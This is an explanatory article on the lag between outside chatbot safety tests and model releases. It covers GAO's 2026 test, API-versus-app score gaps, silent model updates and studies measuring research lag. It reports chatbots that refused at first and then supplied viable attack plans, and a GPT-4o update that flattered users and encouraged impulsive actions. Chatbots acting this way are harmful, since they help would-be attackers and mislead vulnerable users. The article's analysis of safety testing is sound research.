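# Can chatbot safety improvements be verified when tests lag behind releases?

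## What is being tested, and why results describe older versions

In an outside safety test, people who do not work for a chatbot's developer send the chatbot requests it should refuse or handle with care, then score its answers. When they publish failures, the developer may reply that the chatbot has since improved. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, obtained attack-planning information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, became public on 18 November. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, replied that GAO had tested "an older version of ChatGPT" and that the company had made "considerable safety improvements since then", according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

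### The parts of a deployed product

A chatbot is built around a model, a large neural network that the developer shapes by training. Training produces a series of saved states, called checkpoints, and the developer releases one of them. When a person types into the ChatGPT app, the app puts a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions about tone, topics and limits, before the user's words. Filters may screen the request or the answer. A router may choose which of several models replies, and the app may add material from earlier conversations or a web search. The deployed product includes the model and all these other parts, and a change to any of them can change what the user reads.

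It can be hard to tell which model someone has tested, because a chatbot may switch models during a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a new safety routing system (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, the system could send individual messages to a different model and then switch back. A tester who selected GPT-4o and wrote as a person in distress might therefore have scored answers from GPT-5. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a tester would have had to keep asking throughout the conversation.

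Test results also depend on account settings. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that in August 2025 OpenAI was planning parental controls for teenagers' accounts. Once a product treats teenagers and adults differently, a test from an adult's account no longer shows what a teenager would see. Other safeguards act on the account or the transcript without changing the model's answers. GAO's investigators encountered refusals, removed text and suspended accounts, and only the refusals had to come from the model.

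### The app and the programming interface

Many researchers test chatbots through the application programming interface (API) instead of the app. The API lets a program send a prompt to a model and get text back. This makes it practical to send thousands of prompts, but it skips some of the layers that the app adds.

Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the app and through the closest matching API model, within seconds of each other (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine benchmarks. This average is weak evidence about safety because most of the benchmarks test general ability, such as school mathematics and common sense. The gap was much larger on some tests of behaviour. One test of flattery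 uses pairs of posts in which people ask whether they acted wrongly, with the second post reversing the moral situation of the first, and counts how often a chatbot sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test in the app.

Two systems can rank differently depending on whether they are tested through the API or the app. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8 per cent through the API and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5. In the app, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 90.8 per cent and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9. The two differ in type as well as version number, and with 200 questions some of the difference may be chance. Still, anyone relying on the API figures would have reported that the newer system was better, although it scored lower in the app.

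Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the app's behavior through the API by using system prompts that had circulated publicly. The average size of the gap between the two, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and the amount of reasoning did not reliably close it either. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The developers also do not disclose which checkpoint produces each answer in the app, so part of the gap may come from different models under the same name. Outsiders who detect the gap therefore cannot tell which layer causes it.

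A smaller study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), tested conversations much closer to those in the safety disputes. A second AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas over 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, support for delusions, harmful advice) through the API as in the app. With GPT-5, the app was somewhat worse, and the gap was smaller. There were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, so the sizes of these gaps are rough. But if the direction of the gap can differ between two models from the same company, no fixed correction will convert an API result into an app result.

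### Changes under an unchanged name

A chatbot's model name doesn't reliably identify the version in use. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of an update that went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

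So a person who chose GPT-4o throughout that week would have used the old model, then a new one, then the new one with different hidden instructions, and then the old one again. A test from mid-April would have been out of date on Saturday and current again by Wednesday. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and it later conceded that its release notes had included too little information. A tester working that weekend would therefore have had no obvious reason to record the date.

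The episode also shows that a replacement can be worse than what it replaced, which testers call a regression. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model towards certain answers during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

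On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again, this time to make it respond better to people in distress, but kept the name GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the two models, labelled gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, and reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent. These labels mark dated versions, meaning models fixed at a stated date, which someone with access can test again. Without them, a researcher who tested in September and one who tested in late October would both have written "GPT-5".

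Kirgis and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from mid-August for the same 14 opening prompts, taken from an existing automated benchmark. In August, the GPT-5 model at one API address showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, at the same address, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in method explains the reversal. The update of 3 October is a plausible cause, but the address ended in "latest" and carried no date, so the name alone does not identify the model tested.

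### Where the time goes

An outside test has six stages: design, testing, scoring, review, comment by the company, and publication. Testing can be a small part of the work. The time between testing and publication is one form of evaluation lag.

Designing a test means choosing the chatbots, writing the requests and deciding what counts as a failure. GAO chose its four chatbots from survey and web-traffic data and randomly assigned each to one of two attack scenarios. Testing then took less than 12 hours per chatbot. Testing takes much longer when researchers want many repeated answers from the app. Wang and colleagues sent 1,458 prompts five times to each of seven systems, or about 51,000 queries. To stay within the companies' limits, they sent no more than 150 queries in any three hours. At that pace, a single stream of queries would take six weeks.

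Scoring is slow when it needs human judgment. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade each of 1,120 answers for eight kinds of behaviour, and the assistants agreed only moderately. GAO had to do research, surveil sites and interview experts to find out whether the information it had obtained would work. Reviewers then check the methods and the draft, and the researchers may have to return to the scoring as a result.

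Letting companies comment adds further delay, but it can correct mistakes. All four developers sent GAO written responses. OpenAI asked where particular details in the plans had come from, and GAO referred it to the methods section, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO also discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. It had good reason to withhold the prompts from the public, since they could help someone repeat the exercise. As a result, a developer may be able to rerun a test on its newer model when other researchers cannot.

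GAO dated its report 16 October and released it 33 days later. The tests had taken place in the spring, so they were between five and eight months old by then. Kirgis and colleagues published about six months after their October tests. The interval can be shorter if the test is small and its design already exists. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran its recurring audit, the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), in January 2026 and published it on 25 February. The audit covers 11 chatbots and 10 false claims.

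### Three claims in one reply

When test results lag by several months, a developer can often truthfully say that the product has changed. But a reply like OpenAI's may contain three separate claims: that a new version has replaced the tested one, that the new version does better on the same test, and that it is safer in actual use.

Replacement is the easiest to establish. It requires the dated name of the tested version, the date of the change, and a statement of which users received the new version and whether anyone can still use the old one. The last point is easy to overlook. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI gave users access to GPT-4o again because some of them missed it, so results for the older model still described a model in use. Replacement also does not show whether the new version is better, and in April 2025 the newer version of GPT-4o was worse than the one before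 it.

To show that a newer version does better on the same test, someone has to send both versions the same prompts by the same route and score the answers by the same rules. This same-prompt comparison needs several runs, because a chatbot's answers vary, and it must name the version used as the baseline. When OpenAI presented the October 2025 update, it compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o in some figures and with the previous GPT-5 in others, a difference that heise online, in *ChatGPT*, found hard to explain. OpenAI offered this kind of evidence in the GAO case. It sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Sending recorded prompts to a newer model is called a replay. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and GAO's report contains no independent check of it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular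 AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

Greater safety in actual use is the claim that matters most to the public and the hardest for an outsider to check. Checking it would require comparing how often the chatbot responded badly in real conversations sampled before and after the change, and the developer holds those conversations. A test made of difficult cases cannot replace them. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that error rates on its own difficult tests "are not representative of average production traffic", and it gives separate estimates for live use. Even with full access, small differences in method can affect the result because the relevant conversations are so rare.

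A model's test score may also improve without the model becoming safer in the situations where harm occurs. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards which work at the start of a conversation can fail after many messages, so a model might improve on single questions and remain weak in long exchanges. Use can also become safer without a better test score. If a developer gets quicker at suspending the accounts of people who plan violence, fewer of them will get help from the chatbot, even though the model may answer the old test prompts exactly as before.

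## How far published research lags behind current models

If most published research describes outdated models, developers will often be right to say that outsiders tested an old version. Two bibliometric studies from 2026 analyzed published papers to measure how outdated the models are. One covers several fields and measures the capability gap between the tested model and the best one available, while the other covers medicine and measures the model's age. Neither looked specifically at safety tests.

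### Distance from the best available model

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to 1 April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of the 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 in which researchers had tested a named model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or writing code, and reported a numerical result. They used a language model to sort the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, and coded a sample by hand to check the sorting.

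They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Because most models have results on only some of the benchmarks, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, so a model gains more from a good result on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point difference represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

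For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the highest-scoring model the researchers had tested and subtracted its score from that of the frontier model, meaning the best one publicly available on the test date. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The frontier score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. About one paper in six had no gap because the researchers had tested the frontier model.

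The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, about a third of the rate at which the frontier advanced. So researchers were moving to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the most common model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 4,757 papers for test dates, and only 18.4 per cent stated one. For undated tests, they assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. An earlier assumed date makes the gap smaller, because fewer newer models were out by then. In the main analysis, they also counted papers that said only "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. The table shows how much such choices change the estimated gap.

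| How the gap was calculated | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with undated tests placed 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Undated tests placed on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests placed 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated test date and a scored model | 3.52 |
| Papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |
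| "ChatGPT" without a version counted as the best model in ChatGPT at the time | 2.21 |

The figure of 3.52 comes only from papers that gave a test date, so it doesn't rely on guessed dates, but it may not hold for the other papers. A test date appears in 28 per cent of medical papers and 5 per cent of coding papers, so the dated papers overrepresent medicine relative to coding. Researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully.

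Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers that referred to "ChatGPT" and named the underlying model in their full text. In 119 of them, that model was closer to the frontier than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in the other 70 the gap was the same. Correcting these papers left the overall median gap at 10.45 points, but they were only a tenth of the 1,897 papers affected. The gap stayed above zero under every assumption they tried, but the estimate of "about ten points" depends heavily on which assumptions are used.

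The main figure also leaves out the delay that developers complain about most, because it compares the tested model with the frontier on the day of the test and ignores models released while the paper awaited publication. Assuming that undated tests took place on the day of publication gives a gap of 14.84 points, a rough estimate of how far the tested model trails the frontier when the paper appears. Gringras and Salahshoor caution against attributing the extra four points to peer review, since the two calculations rest on different assumptions and slightly different sets of papers. But the type of publication seems to matter. The median gap was 2.91 points for preprints on the largest preprint server, which authors can post before peer review, and 12.63 for journal articles.

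### Age, tier and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three reasons a tested model can fall short of the frontier. The simplest is that newer models were already out when the researchers ran the test.

Researchers can also test a weaker model without testing an old one, because developers often sell a large and a small model side by side. Someone who tested GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available did this. The authors looked for papers in which the tested model had a stronger sibling, released within 90 days of it and available by the test date. They found 4,014, with a median gap of 12.63 points between the siblings. This median varies greatly with the release dates and capability index used. In 2,588 of the papers, the siblings are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4 by one day, to the release date OpenAI gives, puts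 the pair just outside the limit. The median then drops to 8.54, although the number of papers falls only to 3,965. On another capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

The objection that a safety study tested a small model needs a different reply from the objection that it tested an old one. A failure in a small model remains relevant even when the developer also sells a larger one, because people who use the small model are still exposed to it.

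Papers also often omit the settings used in their tests. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this mode on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 21.2 per cent of full texts and 2.2 per cent of abstracts reported which setting the researchers had used. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Without this information, anyone who repeats a test on a newer model cannot tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor do not convert missing settings into index points, but they propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make researchers state them.

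Overly broad conclusions add to the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the share is growing. If researchers find that GPT-4o mini, without web search, misdiagnosed a set of cases, but write in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, a developer can answer that its newest model does better. That answer may refute the abstract's general claim, but it doesn't refute the finding about GPT-4o mini.

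Gringras and Salahshoor found no reliable overall difference in model strength between papers reporting failures and papers reporting success. Papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, well within the margin of error. Among journal articles alone, they used models 0.9 points further from it, a small difference compared with the median gap of more than ten points. The papers' conclusions are mostly about how well models perform tasks, so this result is only weak evidence about papers on safety failures.

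### The age of models in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured how old models were when research on them was published. They collected 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from PubMed, the main index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For each record, they counted the quarters between the release of the newest model named in the title or abstract and the record's publication. This evaluation lag includes the time both before and after the test. They could calculate it for 5,775 records. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

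Some of this rise was inevitable. The paper's table dates the last release of GPT-3.5 to the first quarter of 2023, so a study of GPT-3.5 published that quarter has a lag of zero, and one published two years later has a lag of eight quarters. If medical researchers had kept studying the same mix of models, the average lag would have grown every quarter even if no one had become slower.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if the mix had not changed. They gave each family of models the share of studies that it had in 2023 and let the lag within each family develop as it really did. A family with no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. A family such as GPT-4, which OpenAI kept updating, ages more slowly because each release resets the count. Together these gave an expected rise of 0.753 quarters of lag per quarter.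 The actual rise was 0.329. The share of the expected rise that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is therefore:

1 − (0.329 ÷ 0.753) ≈ 0.56

The result would be 1 if researchers had switched to newer models fast enough to keep the lag constant, and 0 if they had never switched. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.65. Without any switching, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026 instead of 6.08.

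The exact figures are less certain than this interval suggests, because the analysis had to infer each study's model from its title or abstract. It counted every unversioned "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, even in 2025, when the app was running much newer models. Its table of releases also stops at the end of 2025, so it omits Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in the first half of 2026. A study from the second quarter of 2026 therefore could not have a lag below two quarters, however new its model.

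Both choices exaggerate the lag, but a third understates it. If a study listed its model as GPT-4, the authors assumed it was the latest version available at publication. When they assumed the earliest version instead, the lag grew about twice as fast.

The finding that the gap is widening is more robust. Among studies of model families that were still getting new releases, the gap grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter. This group excludes GPT-3.5, so it avoids the problem of papers that say only "ChatGPT" without giving a version. Gringras and Salahshoor also found a widening gap after they removed all such papers.

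### Why randomised trials studied older models

A randomised trial randomly assigns which patients or doctors use the tool, so the tool's effect is easier to separate from other causes. These trials are the strongest form of evidence, but those in medicine studied some of the oldest models. The model named in the median trial was released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint.

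Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that research lags behind current models mainly because of which models researchers choose, rather than because trials are slow. A trial needs a protocol, ethical approval, recruitment, follow-up and peer review, and can take one to two years. They classed model families as active if they had a release in 2024 or later, and otherwise as discontinued. Of the randomised trials, 62.1 per cent studied a discontinued family, compared with 15.6 per cent of preprints. Among studies of active families, the trials lagged behind other designs by only 0.02 quarters. If slowness were the main cause, those trials should have lagged by more. They suggest that researchers choose the newest model when registering a trial, or design the trial so that they can switch to a newer one.

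The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials studied an active family, and 11 of those named GPT-4. If a team ran its trial on the original GPT-4 in early 2023 and published in the third quarter of 2025, the authors' method would assume that the team used GPT-4.1, released one quarter before publication, and would record a lag of one quarter instead of ten. The method therefore hides slow research in the group where the authors looked for it.

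The opposite happens with discontinued families, where a team that picked GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to publish is counted as having chosen a discontinued model. Only half of the trials that named a model specified its version or gave an equivalent detail in the title or abstract, so some of the 62.1 per cent may have written "ChatGPT" and used something newer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that the group of 22 is small and that slow research may still play a part. Model choice probably matters, since many preprint authors studied newer models, but these data cannot show that it matters more than the speed of research.

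### Old results and false results

The two studies support the most basic part of a developer's reply, that newer models have come out since the test. They do not show that the test result was wrong. If a model version gave harmful answers in March, that remains true of that version after the developer replaces it. The finding is misleading only when someone presents it as describing the current product.

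*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 research records, found that the newest model named in a record was typically about nine months old at publication. It concludes that slower research should stay in use, with a clear distinction between what researchers measured then and what readers infer about now. Age alone is a poor guide to whether a result is still useful. A study more than a year old may still be the best source on a past intervention, while a three-week-old benchmark result may already mislead if it came from a product that routes messages between models.

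A capability gap also cannot show whether a newer model has stopped giving the harmful answers. The benchmarks behind the Epoch index cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model carries out a series of actions), knowledge and writing. The index takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, while a safety tester wants to know how often a model fails. A more capable model might recognise dangerous requests more reliably, or it might give more useful help when it fails to refuse. Gringras and Salahshoor make the general point that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Bin Tareaf and colleagues likewise say that their data do not show whether the systems are safe or effective.

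No published study appears to have measured the lag for outside safety tests in the same way. The figures above may not apply to these tests, because much safety testing is published in places the two studies did not search. Gringras and Salahshoor left out reports that had neither passed peer review nor appeared on one of three preprint servers. That excludes government audits like GAO's and company audits like NewsGuard's, which can appear within weeks of testing. PubMed only partly covers computer science conferences. Safety tests could therefore be more current than medical trials.

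Medical research on safety is old, and little of it uses strong study designs. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' collection, only 0.71 per cent of the records that discuss safety guardrails came from randomised trials or other designs that the team considered strong enough to inform clinical use, compared with 2.5 per cent of all records.

The closest figures on timing cover developers' own tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted the evaluations that developers had published about the social effects of their models. It found that 1,302 of them (87 per cent) appeared when the model was released and 191 appeared later. The later reports tended to be more thorough, but some came very late, such as OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, which appeared a year and a half after the model's release. So developers' evidence can also arrive after a model is in wide use.

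*Silent Updates* (2026) sets out questions to ask about each provider to find out whether newer safety evidence exists. They include whether an outsider can match the model now available through the API to a published safety evaluation, whether the provider repeats and republishes the evaluation after an update, and whether it describes differences between versions, such as changes in how often they refuse. If the answer to all three is no, an outside test of the older model may remain the most recent public evidence about the behaviour it tested.

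## One-time outside tests and the reply that the model has changed

A one-time test covers the versions of a chatbot available on one date. GAO ran such a test on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, and by the time the results were public, all four developers had told GAO that their products had improved. Two other tests, one by a campaign group with CNN and one led by a RAND researcher, had the same problem.

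### How GAO ran its test

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO usually reviews how government agencies work, so testing private companies' products was unusual.

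The investigators used paid accounts in the United States and, FedScoop reported, did not tell the developers about the test. They therefore tested the deployed product much as an American subscriber would use it, including filters and account checks that a test through the API can miss. Because the companies did not know about the test, they could not watch the accounts more closely than usual or change their settings for it.

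The tested versions are hard to identify. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, without version dates. "The GPT-5 series" covers several models, including the two that Wang and colleagues tested that spring and found to behave differently from each other. "Claude 4" could mean any of several models that Anthropic released over about a year. Unless GAO kept more precise records, nobody could repeat its test on exactly the same models, even if the developers still offered them.

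In one of GAO's two scenarios, a malicious user wanted to cause mass casualties with an explosive device. In the other, the user wanted to cause economic damage by attacking the electrical grid. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Random assignment stopped them from giving a chatbot the scenario they expected it to fail, but it could not make the four results comparable. A chatbot whose safeguards failed easily might have had the easier scenario, or the investigators might have been luckier with it.

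### What the investigators obtained

All four chatbots refused some requests at first but eventually gave information that GAO judged useful for planning an attack. Each suggested a method and a specific location in a major city. Two also suggested an exact date and time, and a third suggested a season.

When GAO checked the plans, experts said that the explosive devices would work and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect. IBTimes UK reported that the investigators also found mistakes, including a proposed date that did not match the intended event, some incorrect maps, and some answers that overlooked physical barriers. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it had changed some of the checks for safety reasons and left some instructions untested, and it did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

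Some safeguards acted only after the chatbot had answered. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that both chatbots in the grid scenario later removed some of the information they had given. GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A third company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Late action might stop a user from continuing, but the user still has whatever they have already read or copied.

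GAO published the results under the labels Platform A to Platform D, so readers know that ChatGPT gave usable information but not which scenario it faced or what it said. When OpenAI says that ChatGPT is now safer, the public therefore cannot look up the original failure and check whether it has been fixed. OpenAI may be able to, since GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

### How much four attempts can show

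According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic's reply that the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between the platforms.

One successful attempt is weak evidence of how often a chatbot fails. Suppose an investigator of the same skill would succeed against a given chatbot with probability *p*. A chatbot that failed only once in 20 attempts would still produce GAO's result 5 per cent of the time, so at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, one success rules out only values of *p* below 0.05. Treating the four tests as four attempts on one kind of system gives a stronger result, because the probability of four successes is *p*⁴, which falls below 5 per cent when *p* is less than about 0.47. But this assumes that all four chatbots were equally vulnerable in both scenarios, and GAO had no evidence for that.

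What the test does establish is that each chatbot could fail in this way, and for that one success is enough.

The apparent size of the failure also depends on what one counts. GAO discussed 300-odd prompts with one company. According to GAO's Kevin Walsh, the company said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third responses that steered the user towards something less harmful. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and said that three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was 0.9 per cent, whereas GAO counted one test of ChatGPT and one failure.

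These figures are compatible because OpenAI counted individual answers that broke its rules, while GAO considered whether a whole series of answers helped someone plan an attack. An answer that is harmless on its own can still be useful as part of a plan. For deliberate misuse, GAO's measure better reflects the danger, since a person who wants the information can keep asking after repeated refusals. OpenAI's rate per answer would be more relevant to someone who might come across harmful material without looking for it.

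GAO's measure has its own weakness, however, because the investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. GAO maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That supports the basic finding but leaves open how much of each plan came from the chatbot. A chatbot that supplied most of a plan is more worrying than one that filled a few gaps for experienced investigators.

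Anthropic raised the related objection that GAO had not measured uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the chatbot than without it. Researchers could measure uplift by giving two groups the same planning task, letting only one use a chatbot, and comparing how long they took and how good their plans were. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

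That answer is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary, which says that the chatbots produced within hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and that many of the details were already on the internet, so the result matters largely because of the gain in speed. Without a comparison group, the estimate of weeks or months is a plausible judgment, given how quickly chatbots gather and organise material, but not a measurement. Nobody measured the uplift from the spring versions, so it is impossible to say how much later versions have reduced it.

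### The developers' replies

The four companies agreed that their products had changed since the test, but differed in what else they disputed and how much evidence they offered.

According to CBS News, Anthropic did not deny that someone persistent enough could extract harmful material by lying about the reason for asking. It said it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers. It also described protections it had added since the test. But the company said it could not verify GAO's findings, and in its October letter it asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. A developer that cannot reproduce a failure can add related safeguards, but it cannot directly check that they would have prevented that failure.

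Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that it continued to improve them. It also described its pre-launch checks and cited its policy against using Gemini for dangerous activities. The policy has little bearing on the result, because someone planning an attack will not be deterred by terms of use. The statement about earlier models is relevant, but the published accounts of Google's reply include no figures on how newer models would have responded.

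SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it had improved "every layer of our technology stack". It listed changes to training, to moderation and to the model's tendency to refuse requests with a hidden criminal purpose, and said that these would "significantly raise the barrier" to producing material for attack plans. These claims describe what the company did and what it expects to result, so even if they are all true, the size of the improvement is still unknown.

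SpaceXAI also said that it applies different moderation to different accounts, and that the paid US accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If moderation is looser on paid accounts, GAO's result may overstate how easily a free user could have obtained the same material. The result would still show what a paying US customer could get, and an attacker can buy a subscription.

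OpenAI replied twice. In its response to GAO, it welcomed the agency's work, said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had led to the three inadequate responses. The better-known statement, about an older version, came from a spokesperson's comment to ABC News, according to Tom's Guide. It listed the GPT-6 family among the improvements.

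The reply to GAO is more useful than the comment to the press because it names a model and reports how that model responded to the earlier requests. The press comment shows at most that OpenAI had a newer product. None of the other three companies appears to have reported results on the investigators' original prompts.

The timing supports OpenAI on the narrow point that GAO could not have tested its new model in the spring. According to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. But that was six weeks before the date on GAO's report and eleven weeks before the report became public. The original sessions had taken less than 12 hours per chatbot, so GAO might have had time for a second session with the new model, although checking any new plans would have taken much longer. Readers would have learned more about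 ChatGPT in November from even a brief second session, clearly labelled as such, than from either the spring result or the company's comment.

GAO anticipated the replies to some extent, writing in its report that AI providers "will continue to refine their safeguards". But it also wrote that the technology "in its current state" could be dangerous. The companies can fairly object to that, because GAO tested products from the spring and published no results on those available when it released the report. Walsh went further in an interview and said that the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. Four tests cannot establish that, although Anthropic's remark about testers who misrepresent their purpose suggests that the difficulty is real.

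### Two tests with more answers

A larger test can measure how often a model fails, but the company can still change the model afterwards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, worked with CNN to test how chatbots handle requests related to violence. They collected 720 responses from ten chatbots between 5 November and 11 December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. OpenAI replied that it had since updated GPT-5.1, the model they had tested in ChatGPT.

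With 72 answers from each chatbot, a test can give a rough failure rate, which GAO's single attempts cannot. If a chatbot failed half the time, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, assuming the answers were independent. Answers to similar requests tend to resemble one another, so the true margin is probably wider.

An earlier study repeated its questions many more times. Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, and his colleagues examined how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded to questions about suicide. They wrote 30 queries, and clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. In 2024 the team put every query to each model 100 times, which gave 9,000 responses. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the queries that the clinicians had put in the highest risk category. The models did not reliably follow the clinicians' distinctions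 between the intermediate categories.

Running each query 100 times shows how often a model answers it directly. If the model does so in 50 of the 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A tester who asked only once might have concluded that the model always answered directly, or that it never did. The study covered 30 separate queries, so the repeated runs do not show how the model would respond to other wordings or in a long conversation.

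McBain and colleagues published their study in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. Their results were the most precise of the three tests, but also the oldest by the time they appeared. The published rates could not show how newer versions of the chatbots would respond, so Live Science, a science news site, later tested those versions with some of the same queries.

| | RAND-led study | CCDH and CNN | GAO |
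|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Questions about suicide | Requests related to violence | Planning an attack |
| Test date | 2024 | 5 November to 11 December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Publication | August 2025 | March 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Time from test to publication | 7 to 20 months, depending on the month of testing | About 3 to 5 months | About 5 to 8 months |
| Amount of testing | 9,000 responses from three models | 720 responses from ten chatbots | One attempt on each of four chatbots |
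| Version of ChatGPT tested | A 2024 model | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 series, exact model not given |
| Company reply or later change | OpenAI released GPT-5 in the month of publication | OpenAI: GPT-5.1 has since been updated | OpenAI: the test used an older version, and GPT-6 is safer |

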